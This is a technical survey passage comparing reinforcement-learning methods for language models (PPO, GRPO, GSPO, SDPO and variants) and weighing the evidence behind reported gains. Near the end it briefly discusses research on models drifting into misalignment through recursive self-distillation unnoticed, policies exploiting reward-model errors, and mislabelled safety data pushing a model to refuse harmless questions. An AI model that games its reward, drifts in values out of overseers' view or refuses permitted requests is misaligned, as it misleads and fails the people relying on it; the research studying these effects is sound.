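Sequence-Level PPO beat PPO by 4.0 and 1.7 points. Its lead over GRPO is less convincing because it comes almost entirely from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The time saved is more important. Wang and colleagues report that their method matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster.

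The critic's predictions were fairly rough. On 200 test problems, they had a correlation of 0.64 with the policy's measured success rate, and the critic predicted about 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved. This baseline was still enough, which supports Ahmadian and colleagues' view that variance is a manageable problem.

When training on preferences, the critic could learn to predict the average reward-model score for a prompt. Wang and colleagues designed the method for answers that a program can check and left open-ended writing to future work.

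### The advantage and the probability ratio

Supporters of the bandit view make two claims, and an algorithm can follow either without the other. The first is that all the tokens in a response should share the same advantage value. The second is that the probability ratio should cover the whole response.

| Algorithm | Advantage | Baseline | Ratio and clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Per token | Critic on the partial response | Per token |
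| Vanilla policy gradient | Per token | Critic on the partial response | None |
| REINFORCE and RLOO | Per response | Average of other rewards | None |
| GRPO | Per response | Group average | Per token |
| Sequence-Level PPO | Per response | Critic on the prompt | Per token |
| GSPO | Per response | Group average | Per response |

The ratio matters only because training usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, and after the first update the policy no longer matches the one that generated them. The ratio does not measure which tokens were good.

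### Why GSPO clips whole responses

The team behind Alibaba's Qwen models developed Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) after seeing GRPO training collapse on large models, often irreversibly. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the collapse to the token-level ratio. Reweighting by a ratio corrects for a change of policy only when averaged over many samples, but GRPO has just one sampled token at each position, so noise builds up over a long response.

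The problem was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. In a 48-layer Qwen model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same response. The probabilities of individual tokens then changed sharply even though the model as a whole had hardly changed. The team's earlier fix, Routing Replay, recorded which experts the old policy had used and forced the new policy to use them too, which added memory and communication overhead.

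GSPO keeps GRPO's advantage but uses one ratio for a response of $T$ tokens:

$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so if every token becomes 1% more likely, $s$ is 1.01 however long the response is. The clip range is correspondingly narrow, running from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in the main experiment, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO. When $s$ is above the range and the advantage is positive, or below it and the advantage is negative, GSPO drops the entire response from the update.

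On mathematics and code, GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay. With the same amount of computation, it outperformed GRPO, which did use Routing Replay, even though GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that averaging over a response can clip too many tokens or too few. Suppose one token in a response with a positive advantage has doubled in probability and the others haven't changed. In a 100-token response, $s$ is 1.007, so GSPO discards all 100 tokens because of one. In a 2,000-token response, $s$ is 1.00035, so GSPO keeps every token, including the one that changed too much. GRPO would clip just that token in both cases.

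*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that sharing one ratio obscures token-level credit. This criticism seems mistaken for GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. When tokens have different advantages, the GSPO-token variant can use them with the shared ratio.

GSPO's benefit may come from its clipping rather than its reweighting. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) ran GSPO-style training on mathematics with and without the ratio as a weight, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. With a clip range as narrow as the one above, most weights are close to 1, so removing them shouldn't change much.

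Another team found little difference between GSPO and GRPO on models without a mixture of experts. In *Token-Level Policy Optimization*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained 7B and 14B Qwen models on mathematics, and GSPO beat their GRPO baseline by less than one point on average with each. GPG, a method that uses no ratio, did slightly better than GSPO on the 7B model and slightly worse on the 14B model. GSPO's advantage may therefore be mostly specific to mixture-of-experts models.

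### Token-level ratios as an approximation

Five months after GSPO, much of the same team gave a more favourable account of token-level ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, start from the exact weight for a whole response, which is the product of its token ratios. If each ratio is $1+\delta_t$ and every $\delta_t$ is small, then

$$\prod_{t}(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

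Replacing the product with the sum gives the gradient of an objective in which each token has its own ratio but all tokens share the response's reward. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one. If 200 tokens each become 0.1% more likely, the product of their ratios is 1.22 and the approximation gives 1.20. If they each become 1% more likely, the product is 7.3 and the approximation gives 3, so the approximation is no longer accurate.

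The approximation works only when the current policy is close to the one that generated the responses. The two can differ because the policy may have been updated several times since then, and because the software that generates text often computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

Experiments training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, again on mathematics, fit this account. With one update per batch, a plain policy gradient with token-level ratios was the most stable method and scored highest. Without the ratios, which here corrected only for the difference between the two programs, training collapsed quickly. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and Routing Replay to remain stable.

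Zheng and colleagues clipped by token in these runs and left sequence-level clipping to future work. Their results are hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that token-level ratios are fundamentally unsound. The ratios seem to work when the policy hasn't changed much, and mixture-of-experts models make that condition harder to meet.

Han and Hu show that exact sequence-level ratios give an unbiased gradient for the true objective, but each is a product of token ratios, so small differences compound and a few responses can dominate the batch. For example, if the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, a 1,000-token response whose log ratio is one standard deviation above average gets about 24 times the weight of one that is one standard deviation below.

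Token-level ratios avoid this problem, but their gradient is unbiased only for a substitute objective in which the old policy still generates the partial responses. GSPO also keeps the numbers small by taking a root of the whole-response ratio, but the result is no longer the exact correction that justified using the whole response.

Zheng and colleagues wrote in the GSPO paper that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". By that reasoning, a method that learns a reward for each token also has good reason to keep the importance ratio per token.

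### Variance in long responses

Advocates of token-level credit reply that a single advantage for the whole response becomes less informative as responses get longer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls REINFORCE for language models simple and scalable but says it doesn't fully solve credit assignment. The unbiasedness theorem of He et al. doesn't address this objection because it concerns the average gradient, not the noise around it.

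Ahmadian and colleagues' evidence comes from short texts. Their REINFORCE and RLOO dialogue answers averaged 47 to 61 tokens, while the Llama 3 answers in Yin and colleagues' experiments were about 620 tokens. If each token adds an independent amount to the score, estimating one token's effect takes about ten times as many samples at the longer length. The true factor is probably smaller, because many of those tokens were almost certain to be chosen, but nobody seems to have measured it on preference data.

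Wang and colleagues say that the variance in Sequence-Level PPO doesn't depend on length. This is true of the advantage, which is one number, but not of the update, which adds up a gradient for every token. Han and Hu note that the gradient grows with length and that length often correlates with reward, so the average reward may be far from the best baseline. Suppose half the responses have 100 tokens and a reward of 0, and half have 300 tokens and a reward of 1. If the squared size of the gradient is proportional to length, the baseline that minimizes the variance of the update is 0.75, while the average reward is 0.5.

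A single advantage for the whole response can still work when responses are long. Sequence-Level PPO worked on solutions of up to 8,192 tokens and beat a PPO run that estimated a value at every position. Finer-grained credit assignment can do better if the value estimates are accurate, as with Shan and colleagues' reasoning critic on mathematics.

The gain over a simple algorithm looks smaller on preferences. Q-RM's token scores raised REINFORCE's AlpacaEval 2 score by only half a point. RTO and segment rewards had larger gains, but the baseline was PPO with a single reward. Neither Zhong and colleagues' main chat comparison nor Yin and colleagues' comparison of reward units includes RLOO. If RLOO also beats those PPO baselines, avoiding PPO's critic may deserve part of the credit given to token rewards.

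### What developers use

Some developers have moved to methods without a critic for reinforcement learning in general. In July 2025, the Qwen team reported using GSPO for its latest Qwen3 models. In their December paper, Zheng and colleagues say they left out critics because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to build reliable ones that scale.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continued training of frontier models, also describes GSPO and says it suits mixture-of-experts models. The responses used in training can come from a policy up to five versions old, so how the ratio is handled matters more. A judge runs alongside the training, so at least some of the rewards probably come from judgements of quality rather than exact checks.

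DeepSeek developed GRPO, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* describes as one of the company's main innovations. In its account, a reward model scores each group of responses, so GRPO isn't limited to problems with checkable answers.

This is only indirect evidence about preference training. The GSPO paper reports experiments on mathematics and code but doesn't specify whether Qwen3's preference training used the same algorithm. A developer could use GSPO for reasoning and DPO for preferences. These documents also don't show what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta use, so they can't establish that critic-free methods have replaced PPO for alignment.

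## Self-distillation as a source of token-level credit

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, regardless of what each token contributed. In 2026 many researchers tried to get token-level credit from the model itself. They added information about how the model's attempt went to the prompt, recomputed the probability of each token in the attempt, and treated a drop in a token's probability as a sign that the token was a mistake.

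Self-distillation is a form of on-policy distillation, which uses a teacher's token probabilities to correct text the student wrote, so the corrections apply to mistakes the student makes. The teacher is usually a stronger model, but in self-distillation it is the same model with extra text in its prompt. Inverse-Q*, an early example, used one fixed list of principles as the extra text. Newer methods use text about the particular question or attempt, such as an error message or a correct solution.

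Nearly all the results below concern code, mathematics, science questions or tool use, where a program can check the answer, so they test credit assignment rather than alignment.

### How SDPO scores a token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which later papers use as their baseline. Each round has four steps:

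1. The policy writes several responses to a question $x$.
2. The environment returns feedback $f$ on each one, such as a runtime error or a failed test. If another response to the same question succeeded, SDPO adds it to the feedback as a sample solution.
3. The model processes the question, the feedback and the original response $y$ again, which gives new probabilities at every position. It writes nothing new, so this step is cheap.
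4. A gradient step moves the policy, without the feedback, towards the new probabilities.

The loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, added up over the response:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

The gradient changes only the first of the two. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore feedback. The result is a policy gradient in which a candidate token $v$ has the advantage

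$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

This has the same form as RTO's token reward, but the numerator and denominator differ because of a piece of text rather than preference training.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` excludes its second argument, so the mistake is the `+ 1`. The probabilities below are invented.

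| Token after `range(1, n` | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| `)` | 0.08 | 0.65 | 2.09 |
| anything else | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The policy generated `+`, so a method that scored only generated tokens would lower the probability of `+` without identifying a replacement. SDPO uses every row, so it also raises the probability of `)`, which the policy never generated. In practice, it uses the 100 most probable tokens at each position and groups the rest together.

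SDPO assigns credit less selectively within successful attempts. It shows the model the successful attempt itself as the sample solution, and because the model can copy that text, it will presumably raise the probability of nearly every token in it.

### Richer feedback or finer credit

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest programming problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 48.8% after training with SDPO, and 41.2% after training with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score using a quarter as many responses.

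SDPO and GRPO differ in this comparison both in how finely they assign credit and in the feedback they use, since SDPO uses error messages and GRPO uses only a score. Hübotter and colleagues therefore trained two coarser versions of SDPO. One updates only the most probable token at each position. The other averages the token advantages in a response and gives every token that average, just as GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. The full version did best, followed by the single-token version, the averaged version and GRPO.

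The averaged version assigns credit no more finely across tokens than GRPO does, yet it beat GRPO significantly. Some of the 7.6-point gap between SDPO and GRPO must therefore come from the feedback. One likely reason is that GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, while SDPO can still learn from an error message.

The rest of the gap comes from finer signals, though not necessarily from finding the bad token. Hübotter and colleagues call the full version's lead over both coarser versions significant, but they don't say this about the single-token version's lead over the averaged one. Much of the benefit may come from showing the policy what to write instead, as with `)` in the example. PPO's critic can't do that because it only estimates the value of text the policy has written.

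Another experiment kept the fine-grained credit and changed the feedback. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Text shown to the teacher | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A successful attempt from the same group | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, and the attempt being scored | 39.3 | 44.5 |

With only error output as feedback, SDPO did no better than GRPO's 41.2%, although these runs were shorter than the main one. So token-level credit helped little here without good feedback. Adding the original attempt to the prompt was harmful because it biased the teacher towards repeating that attempt.

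The best evidence that the token scores carry real credit comes from nine very hard problems. Even with feedback in its prompt, the starting model succeeded in under 1% of attempts on almost all the hard problems tested. SDPO still found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation with the same feedback. The model could evidently use feedback to improve parts of a program even when it couldn't fix the whole program in one attempt.

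SDPO also beat GRPO on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a successful attempt from the same group. It averaged 70.2% to GRPO's 66.6% over five tasks and two models, but GRPO scored higher in three of the ten comparisons after five hours of training. SDPO depends on how well a model uses its prompt. It barely helped the smallest Qwen3 model, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

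### Probability after a hint is not value

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, object that SDPO's advantage measures how a hint changes the probability of a token, rather than how the token changes the expected outcome, as a true advantage would.

They illustrate this with the equation $2z+3=11$ and a hint that gives the steps and the answer, $z=4$. A correct solution that starts with "Let's think step by step" can still get a negative total score, because a model that has read the hint would word its solution differently.

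The two quantities agree in one case. Let $q_1(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ among attempts that go on to succeed, and $q_0(v)$ its probability among those that fail. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{q_1(v)}{q_0(v)}=\text{logit}\,P(\text{success}\mid v)-\text{logit}\,P(\text{success}),\qquad \text{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the policy picks "a" or "b" with equal probability, and succeeds 80% of the time after "a" and 20% after "b". Then 80% of successes began with "a", compared with 20% of failures, so the log-ratio for "a" is $\log 4 = 1.39$. Picking "a" also raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.8, which increases its logit by the same amount. A hint would therefore produce good credit if it worked exactly like the statement "this attempt will succeed". A critique or a worked solution may not work that way, and Nguyen and colleagues propose three checks.

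In one experiment, gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, was trained on mathematics and tested on the AIME 2025 contest. For each attempt, another model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one, and the score compared a token's probability under the two. Averaged over a response, the score separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. An outside judge with the same information picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the information was usually enough to tell the solutions apart, but the token probabilities didn't reflect it.

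They also report that the simpler score, which compares the policy with a hint to the policy without one, averaged −0.033 on correct solutions and −0.050 on incorrect ones. Negative averages are expected, because this log-ratio can't average above zero on text the policy wrote itself, for the same reason that DPO's log-ratios don't. Only the small gap between the two averages is informative.

The result was very different for Qwen3-8B trained with SDPO on biology questions, where the hint was the correct answer. The AUC was 0.924 without a written reasoning stage and 0.813 with one, and accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose by 26.8 and 28.0 points, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the AUC as a quick screen before training. But a high AUC may be weak evidence that credit is assigned accurately within a response. A model that has been told the answer will give the final answer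 token a high score when it is right and a low one when it is wrong, which could separate correct responses from incorrect ones even if every earlier score were noise.

If a hint is written from the same attempt it scores, the score may partly reflect how well the attempt matches its own description. Nguyen and colleagues removed this circularity by using hints written about other attempts at the same problem, but the resulting scores weren't useful. The AUC fell from 0.588 to 0.512 with one kind of hint and to 0.416 with another.

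Five ways of adding the token score to an outcome reward reached only 24.2% to 33.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 64.2% for GRPO with the outcome reward alone. In a separate run, 57% to 71% of the total magnitude of the token advantages fell on the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain.

The size of the token term may explain some of this damage. In three of the five versions, it could reach 0.5 in either direction. If three of four solutions to a problem are correct, each correct solution has an outcome advantage of 0.33, so an uninformative token score could reverse the update for many of that solution's tokens.

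The helpful hints also hid some numbers and often included formatting advice, while the wrong ones gave explicit numbers, so these differences in style could have affected the score. The experiment used one model, one 30-problem contest and a score different from SDPO's, so it shows that self-distillation can fail badly, but not that SDPO usually does. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Ichihara and colleagues in which self-distillation kept much of its gain when it used a worked solution to a different problem, even a corrupted one. In that case, much of the benefit didn't come from credit for solving the problem at hand.

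### When a better teacher makes the student worse

Even if the hint improves the model's answers, moving the student towards the hinted model can temporarily lower the student's reward. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove this for the reverse KL divergence that SDPO's basic loss uses. The following numbers illustrate their argument.

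| Response | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a small step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.037 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.695 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.268 |
| Expected reward | | 0.420 | 0.505 | 0.385 |

The step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the teacher-to-student ratio raised to the power 0.1, then rescales them to sum to one. The teacher gives little probability to the mediocre response, so the student shifts probability away from it, mostly to the bad response because the excellent one was so rare to begin with. A student that fully matched a fixed teacher would still improve, to 0.505. In self-distillation, though, the teacher usually changes with the student, so the student may never reach that point.

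Agrawal and colleagues also object that SDPO ignores how an early token affects later positions, a simplification that Inverse-Q* also makes. In a two-step problem they construct, training with this simplification converges to a reward of 1/3, while training with the full gradient reaches 2/5.

Their alternative, DistIL, weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's and passes later disagreement back to earlier tokens. In the table's one-step setting, the initial change in reward is proportional to how much more reward the teacher gets than the student, so a better teacher always helps at first. This guarantee assumes that the feedback makes the teacher better on average. They report that DistIL beat both SDPO and GRPO on science, code and mathematics.

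### Correcting the score and anchoring the teacher

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, try to fix SDPO's score itself. They found that on one programming problem, the score rewarded `import` and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" as strongly as the choice of algorithm. Such tokens fit almost any successful program, so they are weak evidence that a particular program is correct.

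Their method, CREDIT, computes the teacher's probabilities again with an unrelated question in place of the real one, but the same response and feedback. It then subtracts a fraction $\lambda$ of the resulting log-probability:

$$R_t(v)=\log\frac{\bar\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}-\frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log\bar\pi(v\mid x'_k,f,y_{<t})$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is a slowly updated copy of the policy and $x'_1,\dots,x'_C$ are the unrelated questions. Shen and colleagues use $\lambda=0.1$ and a single unrelated question. Suppose that, under the unrelated question, a stock phrase has probability 0.8 and a word specific to the real question has probability 0.001. The correction adds $-0.1\log0.8=0.02$ to the stock phrase and $-0.1\log0.001=0.69$ to the specific word. It would add the same 0.69 to a nonsensical word with probability 0.001, which may be one reason why larger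 values of $\lambda$ did harm.

| Test | GRPO | SDPO | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and tool use, Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| Science and tool use, OLMo-3-7B | 54.6 | 63.8 | 68.2 |

CREDIT adds only about 1% to training time. It raised SDPO's score on LiveCodeBench v6 from 48.1 to 49.8. The gain on OLMo was 4.4 points, but more than half of that comes from biology, where each score has a margin of error of more than 11 points. The improvement over SDPO is therefore small or uncertain, and the evidence that credit moved to the right tokens consists mostly of examples.

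*SR-OPSD* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that of a teacher that changes during training. If the teacher is simply the latest student with feedback added, errors can build up. In experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, training with such a teacher eventually diverged and reached only 36.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher and 49.3% for a slowly updated one.

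SR-OPSD mixes the slowly updated teacher with the frozen starting model, and shows both of them the feedback:

$$\pi^*(v)\ \propto\ \bar\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})^{1-\alpha}$$

Inverse-Q* uses the same kind of mixture with $\alpha$ above 1 to go beyond its teacher, whereas SR-OPSD keeps $\alpha$ below 1 to limit the teacher's influence. SR-OPSD also replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure with an adjustable order $\rho$. The order controls how strongly training responds when the target favours a token to which the student assigns almost no probability. Reverse KL hardly responds to such a token because it weights each token by the student's probability.

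After 15 hours of training on science and tool use, SR-OPSD averaged 73.6% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 69.2% for both SDPO and GRPO. With OLMo-3-7B, SR-OPSD averaged 68.9%, SDPO 67.3% and GRPO 58.8%. On five mathematics benchmarks, SR-OPSD beat SDPO by less than a point with each of two models. On LiveCodeBench, it led SDPO by 3.8 points with Qwen3-8B and by 11.4 points with the 4B model, but trailed SDPO with the smallest model.

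The ablation gives little support to any one explanation. On physics questions, adding the frozen model helped in four of six comparisons and hurt in two. With the Rényi divergence, its effect was +3.4, +6.8, −2.5 and +3.5 points as $\rho$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which looks more like variation between runs than a pattern. The best of the twelve settings tested scored 82.7%, the same as the main result on physics for this model, so that result is probably inflated by choosing the best setting. Anchoring also doesn't address the objection from Nguyen and colleagues, since a misleading hint would affect both halves of the mixture.

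These papers do provide independent tests of SDPO. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, SDPO beat GRPO by about 7 points on code, as it did in the original paper. But on science and tool use with the same model, GRPO caught up after 15 hours, so SDPO's advantage there was mainly speed.

### Evidence on preferences, helpfulness and safety

Hübotter and colleagues leave alignment in open-ended writing as an open question. They ran the chat benchmark Arena-Hard v2 only to see what training on code had damaged. SDPO and GRPO both made the model slightly worse at chat, by almost the same amount. Its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 12.3 with SDPO and 12.0 with GRPO, and its score on creative writing fell from 13.7 to 11.1 and 10.8, respectively. Inverse-Q* and AlignDistil remain the most direct tests of on-policy distillation on preferences.

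Several papers apply self-distillation to safety. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher and gives it a context that encourages refusal for harmful requests and one that encourages helpful answers for harmless requests. The student sees neither context and learns to match the teacher on the student's own responses. In *EOPSA* (2026), the teacher's prompt for harmful requests calls for an explicit refusal with no partial compliance, and its prompt for harmless requests forbids refusals and safety disclaimers. *PolicyAlign* (2026) shows the teacher a safety policy and uses reverse KL, on the grounds that safety depends more on removing bad responses than on covering every good one.

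These designs resemble Inverse-Q* more than SDPO, because the teacher's prompt describes the type of request and the desired behaviour but not what went wrong in a particular response. These designs also depend on the label. If someone marks a harmless medical question as harmful, the teacher pushes towards refusal at every token, and the student has no other signal to correct the error.

Feedback from users would come closer to human preferences. A user who replies "that's too long" provides the kind of text SDPO needs, without comparing two responses. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) lists users among the sources of feedback that earlier work has tried, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) focuses on them. Nguyen and colleagues' objection is stronger here, because no program can check whether the user's complaint was fair. But their AUC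 check would be easy to adapt. One could take pairs of responses that people have already compared, compute the token scores for both, and count how often the preferred response scores higher.

Repeated self-distillation may also carry a safety risk. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a model can gradually become misaligned even when the process looks harmless. This would be consistent with the instability of SDPO's unanchored teacher. On code, that instability shows up as a falling test score, but a slow change in values might go unnoticed.

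Hübotter and colleagues cite the 2025 technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and a 2025 article from the company Thinking Machines Lab as examples of developers using on-policy distillation. In both, the teacher is a separate model, so neither is evidence that developers rely on self-distillation to train models on human preferences.

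## How far the reported wins over PPO can be trusted

Most token-level methods are reported to beat PPO on preferences. The table lists the conditions behind each win and includes RLOO for comparison, which gives a whole response one advantage.

| Method | Policy | Training data | PPO baseline | Judge | Main gain over PPO | Repeated by another team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 8B critic and reward model, $\lambda=0.95$ | AlpacaEval 2 | 7.5 points | Partly, at 1.5B |
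| Inverse-Q* | Zephyr and Vicuna, 7–13B | Anthropic dialogue prompts | Settings unreported | GPT-4-turbo | 3.0 to 15.8 points | Apparently not |
| AlignDistil | Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, 1.5B | UltraFeedback | Below DPO with Qwen2 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1.4 to 8.0 points | Apparently not |
| ABC | OpenLLaMA 7B | Single-turn dialogue | Little tuning | AlpacaEval 2 | Won 69.3% | Yes, and it lost to PPO |
| RED | LLaMA, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, 7–8B | Nectar, Reddit summaries | One score at the end | GPT-4 | −2.5 to 37 points | Apparently not |
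| SCAR | OpenLLaMA 7B | Helpful dialogue | One score at the end | Language models | Won 56.3% | Apparently not |
| S2T-RLHF | Gemma 2 9B | Anthropic dialogues | One score at the end | GPT-4o-mini | 16.5 points | Apparently not |
| Fine-grained feedback | T5-large | 2,853 marked questions | Reward model 57.2% accurate | People | 6.0 points | Apparently not |
| Claude-2 edits | LLaMA 7B | AlpacaFarm | Copied from earlier work | Claude | 5.1 points | Apparently not |
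| TLCR | Llama 2 7B | Anthropic dialogues | One score at the end | GPT-4 | Won 77.2% | Apparently not |
| Text2Grad | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | One score at the end | AlpacaEval 2 | 2.3 points | Apparently not |
| Q-RM | Llama 3.2 3B | Preference pairs | $\lambda=0.8$ and discount 0.9 listed | AlpacaEval 2 | 1.7 points | Apparently not |
| Segment rewards | Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 700,000 public pairs | Same set-up, one reward | AlpacaEval 2 | 4.0 points | Apparently not |
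| MA-RLHF | Gemma, 2–27B | Summaries, dialogue, questions | One score at the end | GPT-4 and people | Up to 30%, probably in reward | Apparently not |
| RLOO | Llama 7B | Anthropic dialogues | Answers averaged 16.5 tokens | GPT-4 | 32 points | On mathematics only |

The gains are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Those for Inverse-Q*, S2T-RLHF and fine-grained feedback are wins minus losses against PPO, while those for RED are changes in the lead over the starting model. The other point gains are differences between two scores against a common opponent. TGDPO, T-REG and the recent self-distillation methods have no row because their papers don't compare them with PPO on preferences. Zhang, who surveyed 69 papers on credit assignment, also declines to build a leaderboard from such varied results.

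Other teams seem to have compared only RTO and ABC with PPO on preferences. RTO kept its advantage on three of four measures, while ABC did worse than PPO.

### What tuning does for PPO

A badly tuned PPO run makes any alternative look good. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of three adjustments to PPO. (They are a different team from the one that edited responses with Claude-2.) The first rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard mean and spread. The second uses a larger batch than the basic run's 64 responses. The third lets the reference model slowly follow the policy, so the KL penalty allows more drift from the starting model.

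The table adds the adjustments one at a time. The dialogue runs used Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. The code runs used Code Llama 34B, and they tested optimisation rather than alignment.

| Training | Dialogue, reward-model score | APPS, easy problems solved in 5 tries (code, %) | CodeContests, solved in 1,000 tries (code, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 12.0 |
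| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| + rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 15.4 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 21.4 |

On code, whether PPO helped at all depended on tuning. Basic PPO cut the starting model's score on easy problems by more than half, while the fully tuned version beat the starting model by almost 6 points. On dialogue, basic PPO achieved 94% of the fully tuned version's gain. The dialogue scores come from a reward model that wasn't used in training, but GPT-4 seems to have judged only the fully tuned version, so it's unclear whether the remaining 6% improved the responses.

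These results make it less likely that the same three adjustments would erase a lead as large as RTO's. Zhong and colleagues had already rescaled the advantages in their PPO baseline, and they also normalised the rewards and clipped the critic's loss. They used a batch size of 128 and list no moving reference model.

The setting of $\lambda$ is a bigger worry. Ahmadian and colleagues, working on dialogue, and Kazemnejad and colleagues, working on mathematics, both found that PPO performed best with $\lambda=1$, but none of the baselines in the table is known to have used that value. Later work also suggests that small details can have large effects. For example, the ABC and SCAR papers report conflicting results for an equal split.

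DPO provides a rough check on a PPO baseline. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two on dialogue, and it preferred PPO 42% of the time and DPO 30%. The percentages are whole numbers, and if that means there were 100 prompts, the 12-point lead has a standard error of about 8 points. PPO did worse than DPO in the RLOO paper's dialogue experiments, AlignDistil's Qwen2 experiments and Text2Grad's Mistral 7B experiments. DPO has fewer settings to get wrong, so when a PPO run can't match it on the same preference pairs, there is reason to suspect bad tuning. But DPO may also win fairly when the pairs contain better responses than the policy can write.

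None of the token-level papers in the table clearly shows that PPO was tuned as thoroughly as the paper's own method. Zhong and colleagues don't describe tuning either PPO or RTO. Xia and colleagues tuned Inverse-Q* but don't describe tuning PPO. Yin and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, because they used the same PPO set-up for all four units of reward, apart from some tuning of the segment cutoff. On mathematics, the VinePPO team did search over $\lambda$ for PPO.

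### AI judges and reward-model scores

AlpacaEval 2 corrects for AI judges' preference for long answers with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model that wrote the answer, the difficulty of the prompt, and the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled score is the predicted win rate with that difference set to zero. If a model wins 30% of comparisons and its extra length adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning, the corrected win rate is 22%. Arena-Hard's style control is similar but also accounts for formatting such as headings and lists.

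Correcting for answer length can reverse a ranking. In Yin and colleagues' experiment with Phi-3-mini, the model trained with sentence rewards beat the one trained with a single reward by 3.9 points on the raw score but lost by 1.5 points after the correction, because its answers were about 20% longer. RTO's lead over PPO shrinks from 9.6 points to 7.5, so length explains only a small part of it. The leads reported for Inverse-Q* and RLOO were not corrected for length, although RLOO's answers were almost four times as long as PPO's.

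The length correction is approximate because it removes the average effect of length, even where the extra detail was useful. It also doesn't remove any bias towards a certain tone or towards text that resembles the judge's own, which is a particular risk for TLCR and the Claude-2 edits. Even UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI model, so a better score partly reflects agreement between two AI judges.

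A reward model's score is even weaker evidence, because training is designed to raise that score and can exploit the model's errors on unfamiliar text. Xu and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial task that has eight prompts and eight possible responses. Their preference data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs, and the reward model gave high scores to some responses outside the data. DPO similarly favored such responses, in one case raising their probability from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO largely avoided this error because the KL penalty also applied to the responses it sampled.

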